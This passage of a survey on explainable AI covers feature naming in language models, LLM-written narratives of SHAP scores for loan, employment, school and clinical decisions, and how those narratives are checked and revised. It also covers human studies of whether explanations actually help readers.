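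Switching off the feature for this sum would not have revealed the mistake, because under either name we would expect the model to become less likely to give an answer ending in 5. A different sum, such as 21 + 34, can distinguish the two names, because its answer also ends in 5 but the feature shouldn't respond to it. The influence score could be correct under either name. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such mistakes must be much harder to spot in less orderly cases, such as the many different features involved in refusing a request.

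### How language models write and test names

People can't inspect millions of internal features, so researchers usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. A language model then tests the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses three such tests:

- **Simulation:** the model predicts from the description how strongly the feature responds to each text, on a scale from 0 to 10.
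- **Detection:** it decides which texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** it decides whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates fuzzing with a feature for the tight end position in American football. Marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" or "men" in a sentence about football coaches is not.

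A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a name identifies the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined labels that experts had written for 722 features in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they called 101 of the features "plural nouns". On average, knowing the label left about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features. Each label may be accurate, but finding out which "plural nouns" feature affected an answer would require more detail.

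Better counterexamples can make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes texts in which a similar feature is active but the tested one is not. A description as broad as "plural nouns" is likely to fail on these. The study also has two models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's, so neither evaluates its own descriptions.

The scores should be interpreted with caution because, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, most of their variation comes from choices in the naming and testing process. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also warns of shortcuts in the test data, so a tester may not have used the description even when the score is high.

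### How accurate automatic annotation is

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made attribution graphs available for models with public weights. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, and other researchers have since tried to automate this work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features using additional test prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, simply give a language model, GPT-5 mini, short descriptions of the features and ask it to form groups, which costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

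They compared their groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. In one test, a language model received a group's description and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

| Groups | Correct feature description | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
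| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups seem clearly better in the first test, but that test only compares one machine-written description with another. If GPT-5 mini misnamed a feature, the group's description could repeat the mistake and the two would still match. The advantage nearly disappears in the second test, which uses the texts themselves. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so neither test measures how good human names are.

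Patel, Zhang and Hu also tested their method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the method missed them. Strengthening the groups it found made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

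This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but the researchers knew which concept to look for. The 97% doesn't measure how many of the other names in those graphs were wrong. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the calculation. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and used another language model to select ten for review. They found two of the ten interesting.

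Better evidence might improve the names. *ADAG* (2026) describes a group of features using the input words that activate it and the outputs it promotes, instead of relying only on texts in which it is active. This could help name the addition feature, since the 6 and the 9 activate it and it promotes the 5.

However, some features may have no good name. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers tell bad descriptions from bad features. A description may miss a word ending, topic or tone shared by the texts a feature responds to, and a better prompt could fix this. But a feature may also respond to texts with nothing in common, or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily, for example by each responding to only some mathematical terms. A better description can't fix either problem, so researchers would have to train a new set of features or leave the bad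 ones out.

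## Using language models to put scores into words

When a model's features already have clear names, as in credit scoring, a language model can describe their scores without inferring what the features mean. It receives a table of feature names, values and scores and writes an account, which researchers call a narrative, for the person affected.

### From a table to a narrative

The usual procedure has four steps:

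1. Software runs the prediction model on the person's record and computes the SHAP scores.
2. It ranks the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top few.
3. It puts these features into a prompt with some context, and a language model writes the narrative.
4. A person or another program checks the narrative against the table.

Van den Bulck and colleagues give the language model extensive context. They describe the dataset, explain what SHAP scores mean, and provide the applicant's record, the averages for approved applicants, the estimated risk, the bank's threshold and the three features with the largest scores. They ask for a narrative of at most 250 words that explains the decision and tells the applicant what to do next, without including the scores.

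*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) relies on examples more than on rules. The user writes three to five sample narratives, and a language model called the Narrator imitates their style. In one example, a house's 2,090 square feet of living space has a score of 16,382, and the narrative describes the space as raising the predicted price by about $16,400. Most readers will understand this because the scores are in dollars. Attribution scores for credit models are usually changes in a probability, which may be why Van den Bulck and colleagues leave them out.

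The German applicant who asked for 48 months to repay shows what might go wrong. The scores below are made up, and a positive score means the feature raises the estimated risk.

| Rank | Feature | Applicant's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repayment period | 48 months | +0.14 |
| 2 | Checking account | 0–200 DM | +0.08 |
| 3 | Credit history | "critical/other credits" | −0.05 |

A language model might write the following three sentences, among others:

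- **Correct:** "The repayment period of 48 months counted most against you."
- **Sign error:** "Your critical credit history also counted against you." The score is negative, so the credit history lowered the risk. The label sounds alarming, but over 40% of approved applicants had the same one.
- **Invented cause:** "Such a long period suggested that you could not afford higher monthly payments." The table gives no reason for the score. The prediction model is a random forest, which only compares values with cut-offs and contains no rule about what anyone can afford.

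### Checking rank, sign and value

Software can't compare prose with a table directly, so a second language model first turns the narrative back into a table, recording the rank, sign and value that the text implies for each feature it finds. A simple program then compares these entries with the originals. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't show the second model the original table, so it can't copy the answers.

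*How good is my story?* computes a separate accuracy for ranks, signs and values, each with the same formula:

$$A=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j\in E}\mathbb{1}\bigl(x_j=x_j^*\bigr)$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the extracted rank, sign or value of feature *j*, and *x*ⱼ* is the correct one. *E* contains only the features for which the narrative provides that item. If our example narrative describes the checking account correctly, two of its three signs are right, so its sign accuracy is 2/3. The invented cause does not affect any of the three measures.

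Swapping just two features can lower the rank accuracy a lot, because both end up in the wrong place. With three features, one swap leaves a rank accuracy of 1/3.

He and Martens, by contrast, count a value that the narrative doesn't mention as correct. Suppose a narrative covers four features but gives only two values, one of them wrong. Its value accuracy is 1/2 if the check ignores the missing values and 3/4 if it counts them as correct. Under He and Martens's method, a narrative with no numbers would have a value accuracy of 1, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the other two papers.

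The second language model can misread the narrative too. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct. Ranks can be especially hard to extract because they depend on the wording. In an example from He and Martens, a narrative about a football match mentions four features in the right order. But it describes ball possession as "slightly" improving a team's chances of an award and shots on goal as giving a "minor" boost, so readers can't easily tell which mattered more.

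He and Martens therefore had five language models extract the information and vote. This reduced mistakes, but the majority was still wrong about 18 narratives, and all five models were wrong about four of them. If five language models can't work out the ranking from the text, many applicants probably can't either, so some of these cases may be failures of the narrative as well as the check.

### Explingo's Narrator and Grader

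Explingo's Grader, also a language model, checks the narrative directly against the scores, without an extraction step. It also rates how complete the narrative is and how closely its style matches the samples, while a formula grades its length. Zytek and colleagues suggest using the Grader as a safeguard, so that the system could hide a narrative with low grades and show the usual chart instead.

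Zytek and colleagues tested the Grader on 50 narratives that people had labelled as accurate or inaccurate. It matched 96% of the labels, correctly failing 15 of the 16 inaccurate narratives and wrongly failing one of the 34 accurate ones. On a similar test of completeness, it also matched 96%. But the researchers had adjusted the Grader's instructions until it matched at least 95% of the labels in these same sets, so it could well match fewer on new narratives.

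The Grader made obvious mistakes in the main experiment. One explanation gave two features of a mushroom, no odour and broad gills, positive scores for being poisonous. The Narrator correctly wrote that they made the mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but the Grader marked this as inaccurate. In a dataset about malware in PDF files, every narrative got zero for accuracy. The samples used phrases like "the larger file size", and Zytek and colleagues suspect that the Grader rejected such comparisons because it had no information about typical sizes.

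Narrator and Grader both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Producing and marking 2,197 narratives cost about $8.44. The table shows the average marks, each out of 4.

| Samples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| One written by a person | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Five written by people | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| One written by a person, three generated | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

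Samples made the narratives much shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate. Adding generated samples that had passed the Grader's checks appears to have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Zytek and colleagues recommend this combination.

The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Zytek and colleagues list accuracy marks by dataset for their best settings, and these nine figures average 3.2, not 3.8. That is no better than a single sample written by a person. The higher average may leave out some datasets with poor marks. The Grader also helped select the generated samples before marking the results, so its marks may be biased towards the qualities it selected for.

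### Claims the table can't confirm

Language models sometimes invent causes because the prompt asks for them. The prompt in *How good is my story?* asks for a short suggestion of why each feature could have had its effect. For example, a narrative might explain that fouls reduced a football team's chances of an award because people don't appreciate aggressive play. The SHAP table contains a score for fouls but no information about what people appreciate, so it can't confirm or refute this explanation. *How good is my story?* calls such claims assumptions and doesn't count them when measuring faithfulness.

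People also add claims that the scores don't support. One of Explingo's sample narratives explains a prediction about a student partly with the claim that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". This may be true of the data, but a SHAP score for one student doesn't establish it. A Narrator that imitates this sample may make such claims too.

*How good is my story?* tries to detect unreasonable assumptions by measuring how surprising they are to a language model. The measure is perplexity:

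$$\text{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability the language model gives the *i*th token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 1/√0.01 = 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

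This worked less well for assumptions taken from whole narratives. He and Martens repeated the approach in a pilot experiment, found only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret, and dropped it. A better measure of plausibility wouldn't solve the problem, because an assumption can be reasonable and still have nothing to do with how the prediction model works.

### Full marks for an unreliable letter

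Van den Bulck and colleagues print the full narrative that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the German applicant. It scores 100% for rank, sign and value. However, it wrongly attributes concerns to a random forest by explaining that the low checking account balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments". More seriously, it recommends a repayment period closer to 18 months, a higher balance and a smaller loan.

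The language model had little basis for this advice. Its input showed that the applicant wanted 5,096 DM and that approved applicants had asked for about half as much on average. But it received scores only for the top three features, and the loan amount wasn't one of them, so it couldn't determine whether the amount had counted for or against the applicant. And although the repayment period had a high score, a shorter one might not reverse the decision.

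The bank could check the advice by changing 48 months to 18 in the record and running the prediction model again. If the estimated risk fell below the bank's threshold of 25%, the advice would be correct about the model. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of the Crafter player in a similar way, but rank, sign and value accuracy don't involve running the prediction model.

A narrative can also mislead by leaving out the smaller scores. Suppose the average estimated risk is 30%, so the scores must add up to 40 percentage points for this applicant. The three scores in the made-up table add up to only 17 points, and the other 14 features account for the remaining 23, more than half of the difference. A narrative about the top three could be correct in every detail and still give the applicant the wrong idea of why the bank refused the loan. It would also count as complete, because the researchers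 measure completeness only for the top three.

The averages in the prompt can cause another problem, because SHAP scores usually compare a person with the whole population, while Van den Bulck and colleagues supply averages for approved applicants only. An applicant might have savings of 3,000 when the average is 2,000 among all applicants and 5,000 among approved ones. The savings could easily have a favourable score, yet the narrative would describe them as low. Both would be correct, but they seem to contradict each other, and a language model might resolve this by wrongly writing that the savings counted against the applicant.

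### Revising a narrative until it passes

If a check finds an error, the obvious next step is to ask for a revision. To automate this, He and Martens gave several copies of a language model different roles. A narrator writes the text, and an evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values and lists any mismatches. In some versions, a critic adds instructions on how to fix each error. In others, a coherence agent also suggests ways to make the text read better.

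They started with 100 narratives about five datasets, with four features in each narrative. An older DeepSeek model had written them, and He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. The table shows how many narratives still contained errors when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all the roles.

| Feedback to the narrator | Before revision | After one revision | After two revisions |
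|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Instructions written by fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Instructions summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Rule-based instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Summarised instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 20 | 28 |

Claude did best when it was given only a list of errors. The critic's instructions usually worked, but in rare cases they told Claude to move sentences that were already in the right order, when the problem was a misleading phrase. In one narrative, the fourth most important feature correctly came last, but the sentence about it began with "most critically". The critic asked for a different order and no other changes, so the phrase stayed. With only the list of errors, Claude was free to change the wording, and it often made the ranking clearer, for instance by calling a feature the "second most impactful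 factor".

Other models needed the instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, left errors in 14 narratives when it received only the list, and in 5 when it received summarised instructions. When He and Martens allowed nine revisions instead of two, the results changed little because most models had stopped improving by the second.

The coherence advice largely cancelled out the corrections. To make the text flow, the coherence agent might suggest grouping similar features, which changes their order of importance. It could also suggest reversing a feature's influence to match common sense. A bank that asks for smooth, sensible prose may therefore get a less accurate explanation.

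The fall from 30 to 3 may slightly overstate the improvement, because the evaluator that guides the revisions also counts the remaining errors. If it misses a certain kind of error, the narrator gets no feedback about it and the final count doesn't include it. He and Martens manually reviewed the narratives that the evaluator had rejected, but not the far larger number it had passed. They considered missed errors rare because the validation test in *How good is my story?* had found none. That test used a different language model and narratives that had not been revised to satisfy a checker.

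### When a good value sounds bad

Common-sense assumptions also affect a language model's first drafts. One student in He and Martens's data had no family support, and according to the SHAP table this increased the predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it reduced the chance.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They trained random forests on German loan applications, a survey of Saudi employees, and records of Portuguese secondary-school students and US law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and linked each prediction to a decision: a refused loan, a refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes or rejection by a law school. Five language models then explained each decision. The table gives the results as percentages, along with the providers' output prices at the time.

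| Language model | Value accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 92.4 | 98.6 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 94.4 | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 80.5 | 89.7 | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 72.5 | 71.2 | $0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 | $0.10 |

All five models usually copied values correctly. The two small ones did much worse on signs, where random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so newer small models may be better.

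In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this mistake with more than half of all helpful features, while Claude made it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the scores.

On the German data, three values caused 43% of the sign errors: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. All three sound like bad news but lowered the estimated risk in these cases. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so at least 80% of the time.

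An error that matches readers' expectations is worse than a random one, because neither the applicant nor a bank employee is likely to question it. Surprising scores are also the most worth reporting. If a "critical" credit history lowers the estimated risk, the bank may have a problem with its data or its model, and a narrative that misstates the effect hides that problem.

### Errors that follow the person's record

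Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the narratives treated different groups equally, even though none of the prediction models used protected attributes such as gender, age or race. They generated each narrative with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one attribute changed. If an error remains after the change, the rest of the record must be causing it.

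The clearest example comes from the Saudi data, where the prediction was that an employee would leave. Having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

This mistake affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, but only 26% of men did. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A woman who received a narrative with this mistake might wait to gain more experience before applying for promotion again, and lose an advantage by doing so.

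Employees aged 30 or under had the same problem. Their most important feature had the right sign in 34% of cases, compared with 67% for older employees. When the researchers labelled the younger employees as older and left the rest of their records unchanged, the figure fell only to 32%. GPT-4o mini's errors came from the employees' experience rather than their age, so removing age from the prompt may not correct them.

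Other errors occurred when the prompt seemed to contain no reason for the decision. A third of the students had to take remedial classes even though all three of their top features pointed towards passing, because the threshold was an estimated 10% risk of failing. The narratives could have truthfully explained how low the threshold was, or that smaller factors outweighed the favourable ones. Instead, Mistral Large and Ministral often presented strengths as weaknesses. They wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

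Students in poor health were in this position more often (44%) than the others (25%). Without the protected attributes in the prompt, Ministral's sign accuracy was 56% for students in poor health and 75% for those in good health, while Mistral Large's was 83% and 92%.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts too. In explanations for employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they had "limited external offers" and explained why this might count against them. It did so in 6 of 38 cases when it was given the protected attributes and in 20 when it wasn't. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't know of a remedy that works for every model, but withholding information isn't safe for a model this weak.

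### Errors that follow the label

The two most expensive models, Claude and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, but they treated people differently in other ways when the input included a protected attribute.

In the law school narratives for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, Claude added that gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers changed the non-white applicants' race to white, their share dropped to 10%, so the race label itself caused the difference.

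The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. Narratives that included it mentioned 11% of the applicant's other features, compared with 24% for narratives that didn't. Non-white applicants therefore received less information about their own case when the prompt included their race. Their narratives covered 15% of these features, compared with 28% when the prompt didn't include race.

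GPT-4o mini used information about students' health in a more harmful way. It mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poor health and 2% for the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, despite a statement in the prompt that the prediction model hadn't used it. The rank and sign checks can't catch this invented cause because health has no SHAP score to compare it with.

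Van den Bulck and colleagues also measured tone, using lists of positive and negative words. The score is the number of positive words minus negative ones, divided by the total of both. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling girls as boys lowered the girls' average to 0.36. The label clearly has a small effect. In a narrative with 20 such words, the gap between 0.44 and 0.37 is equivalent to changing less than one word from negative to positive. The word lists come from research on product reviews, and nobody tested whether students would notice the difference.

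Only Claude and GPT-4.1 without access to the protected attributes produced no significant differences between groups on any measure. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Using these models also costs more and requires sending applicants' records to another company. An organisation that wants to keep those records private could run a small model such as Ministral on its own computers, but its applicants would get less accurate explanations.

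### Who rated the clinical narratives

In medicine, a narrative can draw on more than the scores. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model then explains the prediction using the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, the medical terminology SNOMED CT, and a list of clinical thresholds that the researchers compiled.

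Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP scores. On "human-aligned" measures, the narratives averaged 0.807 and the plain text 0.558. Despite the name, a language model did the rating, not clinicians. The researchers used Qwen2.5 to write the narratives and a different model, gpt-oss, to judge them, so that no model would judge its own output.

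| Quality rated by the language model | Plain text of scores | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narratives were hardly better on faithfulness. Almost all of their advantage came from seeming more plausible, more useful and easier to understand. They also contained clinical notes and medical background that the plain text lacked, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better prose from that of more information.

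The averages cover 30 runs, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues regenerated the narratives from the same patient's data each time. The runs therefore show how much the ratings varied between versions of the text, but not how well the system would explain predictions for other patients.

The printed example shows how far a narrative can go beyond its scores. It links low oxygen levels to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys and more breathing support. A doctor may agree with all of this, but the prediction model estimates only the risk of death, and a SHAP score for oxygen levels is not evidence that a particular treatment would help.

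To reduce errors, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used ordinary code to write the parts of the narrative that list features, values and effects, and used the language model to interpret them. This seems sensible, since code copies the sign of an effect from a table whether or not the sign is plausible. The language model still added information that wasn't in its sources. Gemma 3, a smaller model, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP, not in place of it, and plan to ask clinicians to assess them next.

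## How people read and use the explanations

If clinicians do rate the heart failure narratives, the ratings will show how much they like the text, but not whether reading it improves their decisions. Studies with human readers measure four outcomes, and researchers often treat success on one as evidence of success on another. The table shows how to test each outcome with a bank employee who reads explanations of loan decisions.

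| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask her whether it is clear, convincing or trustworthy |
| Predicting the model | Ask her what the model would decide if the applicant earned more, then run the model |
| Noticing mistakes | Include cases that the model gets wrong and see whether she objects |
| Making better decisions | Check whether her borrowers repay more often than those of a colleague who sees no explanations |

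Agreeing with the statement "I understand how the model works" counts as liking, because it is the reader's opinion of her own understanding. Measuring the other three outcomes requires comparing the reader's answer with a correct one.

A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Readers may be satisfied with the explanation "your age and your income counted equally against you" and still be unable to predict whether a higher income alone would secure the loan. Someone who can predict the model's decisions perfectly may still not notice when those decisions are wrong.

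### Apartment prices with the weights on display

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured the last three outcomes separately. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, which used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for all but one of the 12 test apartments, so the main difference between the four groups was what they saw of the model.

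For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures:

$$|m-u_m|,\qquad |m-u_a|,\qquad |a-u_a|$$

Here *m* is the model's prediction, *u*ₘ is the person's guess at that prediction, *u*ₐ is the person's estimate of the price, and *a* is the actual price. The measures show how well people guess the model's prediction, how closely they follow it, and how accurate their final price estimates are.

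People who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw eight were the worst. But those who saw two weights didn't follow the model more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions, though they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

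The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predictions were much too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no actual price to measure errors against. The apartment with two bathrooms was real, and people who saw the weights made larger errors on it than people who didn't. People who had no model at all made smaller errors than both groups.

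A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and could then revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated the "weight of advice":

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where *u*₁ is the first estimate and *u*₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Again, people who saw two weights gave the model's advice about as much weight as people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. But people who saw weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layouts.

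The fourth experiment supports this explanation. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself. A bank could apply both lessons by asking employees for their own assessment before showing them an explanation, and by marking unusual applications.

Shorter explanations may help with some tasks and not others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people picked the more accurate of two models. This is compatible with the apartment experiments, because predicting a model's output is a different skill from judging its accuracy.

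### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Experts have trouble with attribution plots too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted six common problems in census income data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature. The study mainly measured whether participants noticed the problems, and on average they found 2.5 of the six.

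The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike in the model's predictions at that age. Only four participants questioned it. One saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Education also appeared twice in the data, the same duplication that made Mr Y's QII report hard to interpret, and three participants noticed. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the task without plots, so we can't tell from this study whether the plots helped or hindered them.

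Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave about half of them false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false explanations had less confidence in the model. But they considered the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model as equally ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably.

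Most participants misunderstood what the plots measure. For the plot that explains a single prediction, only 5.6% described the score axis accurately, and 55% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. Participants read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, although the two tools explained different models. Those with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

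### Predicting the model's next answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether a model would classify film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000. They did this first without explanations and then with them.

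In one test, the students predicted the model's answers for cases other than the ones explained, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. In the other, the students saw an explanation of one case and predicted the model's answer for an edited version of it. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, much like a counterfactual. A fourth method shows a prototype, which is a similar example from the training data. The fifth combines the other four. The table shows how much the explanations changed the share of correct predictions, in percentage points, and how students rated them on a scale from 1 to 7.

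| Explanation | Change, film reviews | Change, census income | Rating, film reviews | Rating, census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's result on the census data was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved predictions about edited cases by 9.5 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would probably look significant even if none of the explanations worked. But some combinations of method and dataset had only about three participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful method.

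One film review shows why a correct explanation may not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and according to the Anchors rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make that answer very likely. In the edited review, "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The rule no longer applied, so the students could not use it to predict the new answer, which was negative.

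Students' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated the combination among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. For film reviews, the estimated change in the share of correct answers for each extra rating point ranged from a drop of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. The true relationship could be weakly positive, but researchers can't rely on that if they only collect ratings.

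### Convincing stories

That makes it hard to interpret the best-known result about narratives. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to turn SHAP scores into short stories. They asked 66 members of the public whether each story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction, and these readers said yes in 93.2% of cases. A group of 36 data scientists, who also saw the SHAP scores and a plot, said yes in 77.8% of cases.

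These figures measure how much people liked the stories. The public saw the stories without the scores, so they couldn't check whether the stories reported the scores correctly. Martens and colleagues had also prompted GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story, and the survey in effect confirmed that it had. One story in their paper says a refused loan applicant lives in their own house, but the accompanying table lists the applicant as renting. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong.

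Another of their surveys shows that a story can convince people without containing any information about the model's reasons. The researchers showed 82 people photographs that a model had misclassified, such as a lighthouse it labeled a missile. People wrote their own explanation and then compared it with one from GPT-4. When the researchers told GPT-4 which part of the picture changed the model's answer when blurred, people found 75.4% of its explanations at least as convincing as their own. Without that information, the figure was still 66.8%.

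Martens and colleagues tested whether people understood the stories by asking 68 people to act as bank employees. Each person answered four questions using stories and the same four using SHAP plots.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
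| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The difference was significant for the first two questions. This result is much better evidence for narratives than the 93.2%, because most of the questions had correct answers. But the prompt required every narrative to end with a summary, which must have made it easier to choose the right summary in the first question. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the difference may come from easier cases.

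The second question comes closest to testing whether people can predict what the model will do. With stories, people did 16 percentage points better, though over a third were still wrong. They may also have relied on common sense, since SHAP scores alone can't always show which way a change would move the decision. A stricter test would include cases where common sense gives the wrong answer, like the "critical" credit history that lowered the estimated risk.

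In the last row, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the model's, so the row doesn't measure whether people made better decisions. A good explanation might well persuade an employee that the model was wrong, and that employee's answer would be marked incorrect.

People's impressions of their own speed were also unreliable. In this survey, 72% preferred the stories for speed, but people took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot.

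### Feeling that one understands

Better language models can make explanations more appealing without making them more useful. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation plots, including SHAP, LIME and heatmaps. Everyone saw each plot alone and with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such plots gained the most.

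None of these people were asked what a plot meant, so the study measured only liking. Truss and colleagues use the term "perceived understanding" and acknowledge that they didn't test understanding objectively. They also found much of the rise in trust was statistically linked to the rise in perceived understanding. This fits the idea that people trust what they think they understand, but it would be equally true of people who had misunderstood the plot.

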